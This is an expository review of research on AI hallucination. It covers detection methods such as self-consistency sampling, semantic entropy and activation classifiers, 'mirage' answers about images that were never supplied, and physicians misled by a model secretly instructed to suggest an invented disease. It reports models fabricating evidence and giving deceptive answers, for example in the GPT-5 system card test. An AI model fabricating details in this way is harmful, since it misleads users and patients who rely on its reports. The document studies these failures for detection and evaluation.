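*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a user asked a model to identify a locomotive in a photograph and say what year it was introduced. The model correctly identified it as number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway, a number visible on its front in the photograph. It then dated the locomotive's model line to 1939 and this locomotive to 1945, and said the railway bought it in 1964. The reference answer gives 1949 as the year of introduction, so an automatic judge marked the answer as contradictory.

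That verdict is debatable even with a reference. A manufacturer could launch a line in 1939 and a railway could introduce one of its locomotives in 1949, so those two dates don't necessarily conflict. The 1964 purchase is harder to reconcile with 1949. A user would need railway records to resolve this, because the photograph shows only the locomotive's number.

The example comes from a test with about 1,500 questions about images. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59%. Both models are now old. In a validation study, human raters agreed with only 63% of the contradictions that the judge flagged. The scores also combine errors that a user could see with errors in the background information. In one visible error, a model described an artist's signature as white text inside a mural, when it was black text below the mural.

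Missing knowledge may not explain most of these errors. On the leaderboard's separate set of questions, which models answer from memory, GPT-5 mini got 16% right and GPT-5 got 56%. On the questions about images, they scored almost the same, at 41.5% and 44.1%. The two sets cover different facts and use different scoring, so this isn't a controlled comparison like the same-fact experiments. But GPT-5 mini's much weaker recall seems to have had little effect on its score when it was given an image.

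## Can fabrication be detected without anything to check against?

A user who reads a model's claim that a fire destroyed a town hall's tower in 1911 may have no record to check it against, but can still ask the model for the date again. If it answers 1911, then 1897, then 1924, at most one of those dates is right. The user can then tell that the model is probably guessing, even without learning anything about the building.

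Several detection methods automate this idea. Others examine the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or the probabilities it assigned to its words. All of these methods measure how strongly the model favors its answer, not whether the answer is true, so they help only if models favor inventions less strongly than facts they have learned.

### Comparing repeated answers

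Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain the reasoning in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions and pick one roughly at random. Repeated answers should therefore agree about Messi but differ about John Smith.

SelfCheckGPT first generates the answer under test with the randomness turned off. It then generates N more answers to the same prompt with the randomness on. In the best of five versions, a language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the new answers, and judges whether the new answer supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5. If xₙ is the score from the n-th new answer, the sentence's overall score is

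S = (1/N) × Σₙ xₙ

Suppose a chatbot writes 20 more biographies of the retired schoolteacher, and only two of them support the sentence about Kenya. The other 18 don't, so the sentence scores 18/20 = 0.9, a strong sign that the chatbot invented it.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured each detector's performance by the area under its precision–recall curve. For finding false sentences, SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best measure that used GPT-3's own word probabilities and about 73 for random guessing. Finding accurate sentences was harder, and SelfCheckGPT reached 67.1, compared with 27 for random guessing. A low SelfCheckGPT score was therefore much weaker evidence that a sentence was accurate than a high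 score was that it was false.

The researchers then replaced the 20 extra answers with a real reference, the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. This barely changed the score for false sentences (93.6) and raised the score for accurate ones to 73.1. Comparing GPT-3's answers with each other therefore achieved most of what the reference could. But the reference was only one paragraph long, and GPT-3 made far more mistakes than current models do. They also chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones, so the test didn't cover anyone like the schoolteacher.

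### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and still agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning before they measure disagreement. Two answers belong to the same group if each logically implies the other, which a language model judges. For a question x, the semantic entropy is

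SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where c is a group and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into it. The standard version estimates P(c | x) from the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. A "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works for chatbots that don't reveal their probabilities. The two performed about equally well.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times where the teacher worked in the 1980s. Five answers name Kenya, three name Tanzania and two name India. The discrete version gives

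SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

If all ten answers name Kenya, there is one group with a probability of 1, so

SE = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Ten different countries would give the highest possible value for ten answers, ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

In the first case, if the teacher worked in only one country, at least five of the ten answers must be false, and we can tell this without a staff register. An entropy of zero is much harder to interpret, because the model could be repeating either a fact it learned or a falsehood.

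Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Entropy that ignores meaning averaged 0.69, and a method in which the model judges its own answer averaged 0.70. Semantic entropy did best, with an average of 0.79, but it still misranked about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers.

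Some of the method's mistakes came from how it grouped answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both matched the reference answer, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged a problem.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different things. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times. On 150 claims by GPT-4 about 21 people, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

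Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call "confabulations". For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training text repeats a misconception. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however the question is worded.

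### Classifiers trained on activations

Generating ten or twenty extra answers takes a lot of computation. A classifier can instead use the model's activations from a single answer. Researchers collect answers labelled true or false, record the activations for each one, and train a small network to predict the label. The trained classifier can then be used without a reference, although researchers need one to label the training answers.

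The classifier may also learn what errors look like in one set of questions and fail on another. Farquhar and colleagues found this with a simple classifier. It did worse than semantic entropy on familiar kinds of questions, and its performance dropped further on unfamiliar ones.

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested how well such classifiers carry over, using six fairly small open models that can write both English and Arabic. Their classifier used the changes in activations and attention from layer to layer, along with word probabilities. The questions came from TruthfulQA, an English collection with many questions about common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of it; and HalluScore, a separate Arabic collection. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

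The table gives the AUROC for each combination, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, English | 0.72 | 0.67–0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.75 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HalluScore | HalluScore | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.63 | 0.43–0.78 |
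| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.58 | 0.44–0.66 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.55–0.86 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.44–0.74 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, English | 0.59 | 0.51–0.65 |

Classifier performance dropped more when the language changed than when the questions changed within Arabic. The results varied a lot between models. A classifier trained on Phi-4-mini's English answers did as well on that model's Arabic answers as one trained on Arabic, but a classifier transferred the same way for Silma scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

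Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals carry over for most models. That seems too strong for transfer from Arabic to English, where four of the six models scored below 0.60. Each test set had only about 200 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

These methods all assume that a model is more uncertain when it hallucinates. Agnimo and colleagues tested this assumption with 46 measures of uncertainty, which they call estimators. Some use word probabilities, attention or other activations from one answer. Others compare ten sampled answers, or ask the model to judge its own answer.

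Only one of the four tasks, RAGTruth, gives the model a source. Models summarize articles, answer questions from passages, or turn data into prose, and human annotators mark any words that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The other three tasks come from HalluLens and cover short questions (PreciseWikiQA), long answers (LongWiki) and made-up names (NonExistentRefusal), all without a source. A Llama model judged those answers.

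RAGTruth has human labels for only a few models' answers, so the study covered only Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. The table shows the average AUROC across those three models for some of the estimators. Claim-conditioned probability measures how much probability the model gave to words that keep the meaning of its answer rather than contradict it. The last two rows are comparisons, not estimators. AlignScore is a program that compares the answer with a reference text.

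| Measure | RAGTruth (source supplied) | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
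| Distance from typical activations | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore, best version | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

None of the 46 estimators worked well everywhere. The best scores were 0.75 on short questions and 0.65 on long answers. On RAGTruth and the made-up names, counting the words in the answer worked about as well as the best estimators.

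Answer length helps predict hallucination on RAGTruth partly because a single unsupported phrase makes the whole answer count as hallucinated, and a longer answer has more room for one. Llama 2 13B hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, word count was almost useless, but some estimators remained informative for Mistral, so length doesn't fully explain their performance.

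Semantic entropy did worst on the task with a source, which the method never compares with the answer. Two faithful summaries can select different facts, and semantic entropy probably counts that as disagreement.

These results don't isolate the effect of supplying a source, because the tasks also differ in other ways. RAGTruth answers average 194 tokens, while the reference answers in PreciseWikiQA average about six. LongWiki also requires long answers but supplies no source, and semantic entropy was little better than chance there too. The length and type of answer may therefore matter more than the presence of a source.

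The ranking of the estimators depended heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model, but ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. On RAGTruth, the estimators ranked in much the same order whether the source contradicted a claim or merely failed to support it, so this distinction affected the ranking less than its importance in the surveys would suggest.

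The three models are old and weak, and they answered 86% to 93% of the PreciseWikiQA questions in the analysis incorrectly. Llama 2 7B contributed 130 correct answers to compare with 1,637 wrong ones. Stronger models might give quite different results.

### When a model repeats the same falsehood

Suppose the chatbot names Kenya all ten times, but the teacher never left the country. The semantic entropy is zero, and SelfCheckGPT doesn't detect the fabrication either.

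In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called the error "self-consistent" if all of them meant the same as the original answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling misses, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

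Tan and colleagues also compared detectors on the two kinds of error, using four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost automatically from the researchers' choice of errors. A self-consistent error has near-zero entropy, whereas correct answers sometimes vary, so the wrong answers often look more certain than the right ones.

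Classifiers trained on activations performed better. They scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones when tested on the same collection of questions they were trained on. Adding a second model's activations as it processed the same answer raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This probably works because different models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

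Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) reports that between 9% and 43% of errors made despite correct knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These figures exclude errors on questions whose answers the model had not learned, so they can't be applied to all hallucinations.

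They also don't cover the schoolteacher, whose career the model never learned. Guesses about unknown facts often vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Adam Kalai's birthday. But if the training text contains many stories of teachers who spent time in Kenya, a model could easily produce "Kenya" every time without knowing anything about this teacher.

Tan and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature than Farquhar and colleagues, 0.5 rather than 1. A lower temperature makes a model favor its most probable words more strongly, so some errors that looked consistent at 0.5 might have varied at 1.

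### Detectors for errors about images

A vision-language model can also repeat a mistake, such as answering "yes" every time a user asks whether the park has a bench when there is none. But here a detector can alter the photograph slightly, without changing what it shows, and ask again.

*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) turns a yes/no question into two opposite statements, such as "There is a bench in the image" and "There is no bench in the image". It shows the model each statement with ten altered versions of the picture, then shows the original picture with paraphrases of each statement. The model's true/false answers form four groups, and a small classifier uses the agreement within and between the groups to predict whether the original answer was wrong.

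Comparing responses across the groups can reveal errors that a single consistency score misses. InstructBLIP often hallucinated when it firmly accepted paraphrases of the positive statement but didn't reliably reject paraphrases of the negative one. If a model accepts both "there is a bench" and "there is no bench", a detector that tests only the first can score it as perfectly consistent.

Ezzati and colleagues compared their method with four versions of SelfCheckGPT and with measures that use word probabilities. The table gives the AUROC on two benchmarks of yes/no questions, AMBER and PhD. For the older methods, it shows the best version in each case.

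| Benchmark | Model | SelfCheckGPT | Word probabilities | UHP Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | InstructBLIP-7B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AMBER | InternVL-4B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| PhD | InstructBLIP-7B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| PhD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| PhD | InternVL-4B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Detectors made for text work on images, but mostly not very well. SelfCheckGPT is also poorly suited to yes/no questions, because Manakul and colleagues designed it for whole passages with many details to compare. The new method did better in five of the six cases. The exception was InstructBLIP on PhD, where both older methods did better, although the paper describes the new method's advantage as consistent.

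The classifier needs labelled examples for each vision-language model, and some of what it learns is specific to one benchmark. On PhD, the classifier's score for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the training examples came from AMBER instead. Ezzati and colleagues haven't tested it on free descriptions, where a model might mention a bench without being asked about one.

Word probabilities are of limited use for detecting fabrication in both text-only and vision-language models, because both are often overconfident. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a model's final internal features support conflicting next words. Compared with five other uncertainty measures, this method improved AUROC by an average of 4%, 10% and 7% on three models. It needs only one answer from the model,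 but requires access to the model's internals.

With an image, a detector doesn't have to rely on the model that wrote the answer. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) split descriptions into claims and remove those with low confidence scores. One score is the claim's probability without the picture, which captures only the language prior. Another is its probability with the picture. A third comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. For LLaVA-1.5, using CLIP scores gave the same reliability while removing fewer claims. This advantage was weaker or absent for the other models.

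The method also comes with a statistical guarantee. If Y* is the filtered description, I the image, L a measure of the errors, λ the amount of error that the user will tolerate, and α the accepted risk of exceeding it, then

P(L(Y*, I) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Without filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an error, and the method could reduce that to 10%. But it also removes some true claims and sometimes returns nothing, which counts as error-free.

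The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the labelled ones used to set the cutoff for removing claims. Li, Yan and colleagues used 400 labelled images and could label more by comparing descriptions with the images. A developer could set a similar cutoff for biographies using well-documented people, but the guarantee wouldn't extend to a biography of an obscure schoolteacher.

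## Are errors about images always easier for people to catch?

A user with the photograph of the park on screen can discover that the bench was invented, but only by looking for it and recognizing what is there. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, only one of five volunteers (20%) caught the false claim that a boat was made of wood. The full set of results is more informative than this single item.

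### Which errors volunteers missed

Pang and colleagues took their pictures from AMBER and had a vision-language model describe each one in exhaustive detail. They instructed the model to include tiny background objects, materials, exact counts and positions, to make "bold inferences" about anything unclear, and never to answer "I don't know". The volunteers then had 15 seconds for each short statement, which was either correct or wrong in exactly one word. They left an item blank if they found nothing wrong.

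The researchers sorted the errors by how many of the five volunteers found the wrong word and how long they took:

- An error is "obvious" if at least four found it.
- It is "elusive" if at most two found it, or if three found it but the median response time was over 12 seconds.
- It is "neutral" if three found it more quickly. The final collection leaves these errors out.

This gave 351 obvious errors and 219 elusive ones, 38% of the total. Obvious errors mostly involved whole objects or the general scene, so the bench would probably be one of them. Elusive errors involved materials, fine details and small-scale relations between things. For example, one statement called a black knit cap a beret.

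The 38% figure is a poor estimate of what users miss in practice. The model had to guess about details it couldn't make out, which probably produced more subtle errors than an ordinary request would. But the volunteers had an easier task than most users. They knew a statement might be wrong, and each statement contained at most one error, whereas someone reading a long description usually isn't looking for mistakes.

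The sorting is also unreliable because each item got only five judgements. If 60% of people would catch an error, the rules would label it obvious about 34% of the time and elusive at least 32% of the time, depending only on which five people saw it. The 40 volunteers were all native Chinese speakers recruited through social media. They gave 4,470 responses, enough for five on each of 894 items. The final collection has 1,259 items, 689 of them correct statements, so the volunteers apparently didn't judge all of the correct ones.

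An error that is hard to catch is still different from a claim that nobody can check. Given a minute and a way to zoom in, many people would probably spot the knit cap, but more time wouldn't help them check the chatbot's answer about Kenya. Some claims about pictures may be closer to the Kenya answer, though. For example, the prompt included a question about whether leather was genuine or synthetic, which people often can't tell from a photograph.

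### Steering a model away from errors that people miss

If users can catch obvious errors themselves, a developer gains more by removing the elusive ones. Pang and colleagues tried to target each kind by changing a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the activations that the model produced for statements with obvious errors, then subtracted the average for correct statements. The result is a direction in activation space. They computed a second direction in the same way for elusive errors.

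To apply a direction, they scale it to length 1, written r̂, and replace each activation x with

x′ = x − α(r̂ · x)r̂

Here r̂ · x measures how far x points along the direction r̂, and α sets the strength of the change. If x is (3, 4), r̂ is (1, 0) and α is 1, then x′ is (0, 4), so the part of x along r̂ has been removed.

The models then judged whether statements matched their pictures by answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The hallucination rate in this test is the average probability that a model assigned to the wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points each direction lowered that rate.

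| Model | Obvious errors: obvious direction | Obvious errors: elusive direction | Elusive errors: obvious direction | Elusive errors: elusive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.1 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 35.3 | 17.5 | 26.6 | 19.4 |

These figures don't support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that each direction works best on its own kind of error. The obvious direction did better on both kinds in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-OneVision, while the elusive direction did better on both in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

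The size of the lead does shift in the expected way. In LLaVA-OneVision, the obvious direction led by 18 points on obvious errors but by only 7 on elusive ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shift was about one point, which means little because the test set had only about 88 obvious errors and 55 elusive ones. Pang and colleagues got better evidence by varying α. At strengths where the two directions reduced obvious errors about equally, the elusive direction reduced elusive errors by more. So the two directions probably differ, but they overlap a lot.

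A lower hallucination rate didn't always mean better judgement. The obvious direction cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hallucination rate on obvious errors by 32 points, but 26 of those points became "Uncertain" answers and only 6 became correct ones. The elusive direction also made the two larger models 3 to 4 points more likely to misjudge correct statements. The models only judged finished statements, so it's unclear whether either direction would stop a model from writing such errors itself.

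### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model can also describe a picture that doesn't exist. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

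The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Teaching notes from the University of Virginia list rates for some of them, including 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

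The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about which tissue a microscope slide showed, with GPT-5 answering kidney and Claude answering heart muscle. Comparing answers across models would expose a disagreement like that, much as SelfCheckGPT compares answers from a single model.

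The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It often answered "normal", but more of its answers were diagnoses of disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They define a hallucination as an unsupported detail added to an otherwise sound task, such as a made-up citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real photograph. In a mirage, the model invents the evidence and then reasons from it. The model can still reach the right answer if the question contains enough clues.

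This distinction is useful, but a mirage is still fabrication. It closely resembles the Kenya story, because in both cases the model has no information about what the user asked and supplies a detail anyway. The description of Storyhouse, the bookshop that doesn't exist, is an even closer match. There is no photograph, so nobody can check "BYR 3342" against it.

How easily a person catches a mirage depends on whether they know the image is missing. Someone who forgot to attach a photograph may realize it when they read a description of something unfamiliar. But if an upload fails without warning, the user may assume the answer is about the picture on their phone. They would notice if the answer described a church and their picture showed a street, but they might not notice if it described a different mole from the one in their picture. A doctor who receives only a written report from an automated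 system has no picture to compare it with.

Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in consumer chatbots than in the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a question raised the chatbots' rates to a similar level. Image generators have a version of the same problem. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reports that ChatGPT and Gemini both produced pictures when asked to restore an image that nobody had attached.

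### Can training or filtering prevent mirages?

OpenAI had already tried to train this behavior away. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed important content such as images from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. It then tested the model on questions about charts with the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

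That 9% is hard to reconcile with the rates Asadi and colleagues found for GPT-5 models. The two tests used different questions and judged answers differently, and Asadi and colleagues ran some of the models with reasoning turned off. The training may also have worked well for charts, which resemble the model's training data, and less well for X-rays and license plates.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, later tested 14 other vision-language models on questions from ten subjects and still found high mirage rates, from 57% to 75%. They then used CLIP, the separate model that compares text with images, to check whether the image was relevant to the question before releasing an answer, which reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. This filter classified images as related, unrelated or blank with 83.5% accuracy, so it must sometimes have misjudged relevant images too.

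*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trained ten models to refuse when the image doesn't support an answer. Their mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and they stopped describing blank images altogether. Most of the remaining mirages involved a real image of the right kind but not the one in question, such as another patient's chest X-ray. People would also have trouble with that case, since few patients could tell that an X-ray wasn't theirs. The training also made the models decline some questions about usable images.

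### When the image is there but may not matter

Mirages also limit what people can learn by checking a description against its picture, because a correct description doesn't prove that the model used the picture. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images or videos from six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average.

Part of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% of the questions correctly with images and about 44% without them. It therefore kept 67% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 20%, which is about 31% of its accuracy with images. On a radiology benchmark of yes/no questions, random guessing would get half of the answers right.

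Luck isn't the only way a model can answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On test questions it hadn't seen, it outperformed every leading model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark words its questions and answers, which the radiologists presumably hadn't.

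The researchers also tried removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without an image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the one about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That score is worse than random guessing among five options, so it can't be a fair measure of how well the model interprets images. The filter lowers the score because it keeps questions whose wording misleads the models and discards those they guessed correctly.

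In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behavior inside two open models when the image was present. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to recognize such responses from the model's activations. On radiology questions, these classifiers were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the responses. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

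Another version, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 96% to 97%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the labels also come from comparing the two responses, so the classifier's input already contained much of what defined the right answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the picture and answers from its language prior. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They call this a hypothesis, and their evidence is only correlational. The label "mirage" is also uncertain, because a model that calls the bananas in a photograph yellow, and gives the same answer without the photograph, may still have used the photograph the first time.

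### Images that only specialists can read

Most people can't check a description of a brain scan as they could a description of a park. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* covers 2,520 assessments of how AI models interpreted X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The models misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body in 4.6% of cases, a mistake a patient could often catch. They invented findings in 74.4% of cases, and catching those usually takes a trained reader.

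Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate of those models, at 51.7%, but it is an older model, so the figures are out of date. Giving the models some clinical background reduced the rate of invented findings from 81% to 67%.

A patient can't judge whether to trust a model's findings from its other strengths. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six vision-language models on brain MRI. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate on multiple-choice questions and declined most often when the image didn't show a brain, 75% of the time. But it was also among the most overconfident when it was wrong. In free-text answers about images that didn't support a finding, it invented one 12.7% of the time, nearly the highest rate of the six.

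Readers may lack time as well as expertise. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* notes that people may accept fluent medical errors because they have no time to verify them.

### Doctors and an invented disease

Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues asked 41 physicians to diagnose brain MRI scans with help from a language model. They had secretly instructed the model to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that doesn't exist, as the most likely diagnosis. A Japanese news article by 山下 (2026), *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, reports that 18 of the physicians (44%) included the disease in their list of possible diagnoses.

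Training made a large difference. Of the 26 physicians with six months of neuroradiology training or less, 18 listed the disease, compared with none of the 15 with more training. Because the second group was small, the true rate for such physicians could still be as high as about 18%, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Seeing the scan did little to protect the less experienced physicians. Although a scan can show that a diagnosis fits poorly, it can't show that a disease doesn't exist. A thorough search of the medical literature could show that, just as a search could show that the court decisions were invented.

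Most of the 18 didn't fully believe the suggestion. Fifteen ranked the correct diagnosis first and the invented disease second or third. Their median confidence in the invented disease was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The model's help raised the whole group's accuracy from 52% to 61%, and physicians who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it.

Errors in text alone can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which didn't fully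 protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

These results are not directly comparable with those for the boat and the beret, because Pang and colleagues told their volunteers to look for a wrong word, while Le Guellec and colleagues gave the physicians a diagnosis to make and hid the trap. A fair comparison would require testing the same people on errors about images and errors in text, with the same warning and time to check.

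Even that experiment would have to leave out claims like the one about Kenya, because nobody could mark a reader right or wrong for believing the story about the schoolteacher. Le Guellec and colleagues could score their physicians because they had invented the disease.

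## Do retrieval and citations make fabricated claims checkable?

A chatbot with web search can look for the retired schoolteacher before it answers. If it finds a local newspaper article and links to it, the user can compare the answer with the article, much like the user who has the photograph of the park. If it finds nothing, it can still invent the years in Kenya, and it may also invent an article as the source.

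In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program uses the question to search the web or a private collection of documents, then adds passages that seem relevant to the prompt. The language model answers from the question and the passages together, much as a vision-language model answers from a question and an image. In both cases, the model may rely too little on the passages or the image.

Retrieval also lets an evaluator compare an answer with the retrieved passages, whereas an answer from memory has to be compared with the world. Liu and colleagues note that retrieved passages, like images, can conflict with what the model learned in training. Which one the model should follow depends on the question. If the question is about a detective story, the model should probably follow the passage. But someone who searches for medical advice cares about the passage only as a way of getting the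 truth.

### What can go wrong with a citation

Suppose the chatbot cites a 1986 newspaper article for its claim about Kenya. There are three ways in which the citation could mislead the user:

- The article doesn't exist.
- The article exists but doesn't support the claim. Perhaps it reports that the teacher raised money for a school in Kenya.
- The article supports the claim but is wrong, because the reporter confused two teachers with the same surname.

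If a chatbot cites a newspaper article as evidence that a teacher went to Kenya, a user can search the newspaper's archive for it. If the chatbot invented the article, the citation gives no support to the claim, though the teacher may still have gone. A citation can therefore help a user catch a fabrication even when they can't verify the claim itself.

When a model misreports an article, the error takes longer to catch because the user has to read the article. A mistake by the reporter is even harder to catch, because the link works and the article matches the answer. Only a second, independent source would reveal it. A model can also accurately repeat an error in an image. For example, a model that correctly read the edited map used by Guan and colleagues would have placed Delaware south of Arizona.

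Tests of faithfulness mostly leave wrong sources out on purpose, because they treat the supplied document as correct.

### When the document is already in the prompt

One of the earlier tests of this kind is RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of human-labelled answers that Agnimo and colleagues used to test measures of uncertainty. A correct statement can count as a hallucination in RAGTruth if the source doesn't contain it. This strict standard is useful because a reader who relies on a cited source needs to know which statements came from it.

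The sources in RAGTruth average about 700 tokens, so an annotator can read one in a few minutes. The labels are still useful for testing detectors, although the six models that wrote the answers are old.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in which models write long answers based on a document in the prompt. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, language models judge first whether each answer addresses the request, and then whether the document fully supports it. Without the first step, a model could score well by copying one irrelevant sentence from the document. The benchmark combines the scores of several judges because a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family.

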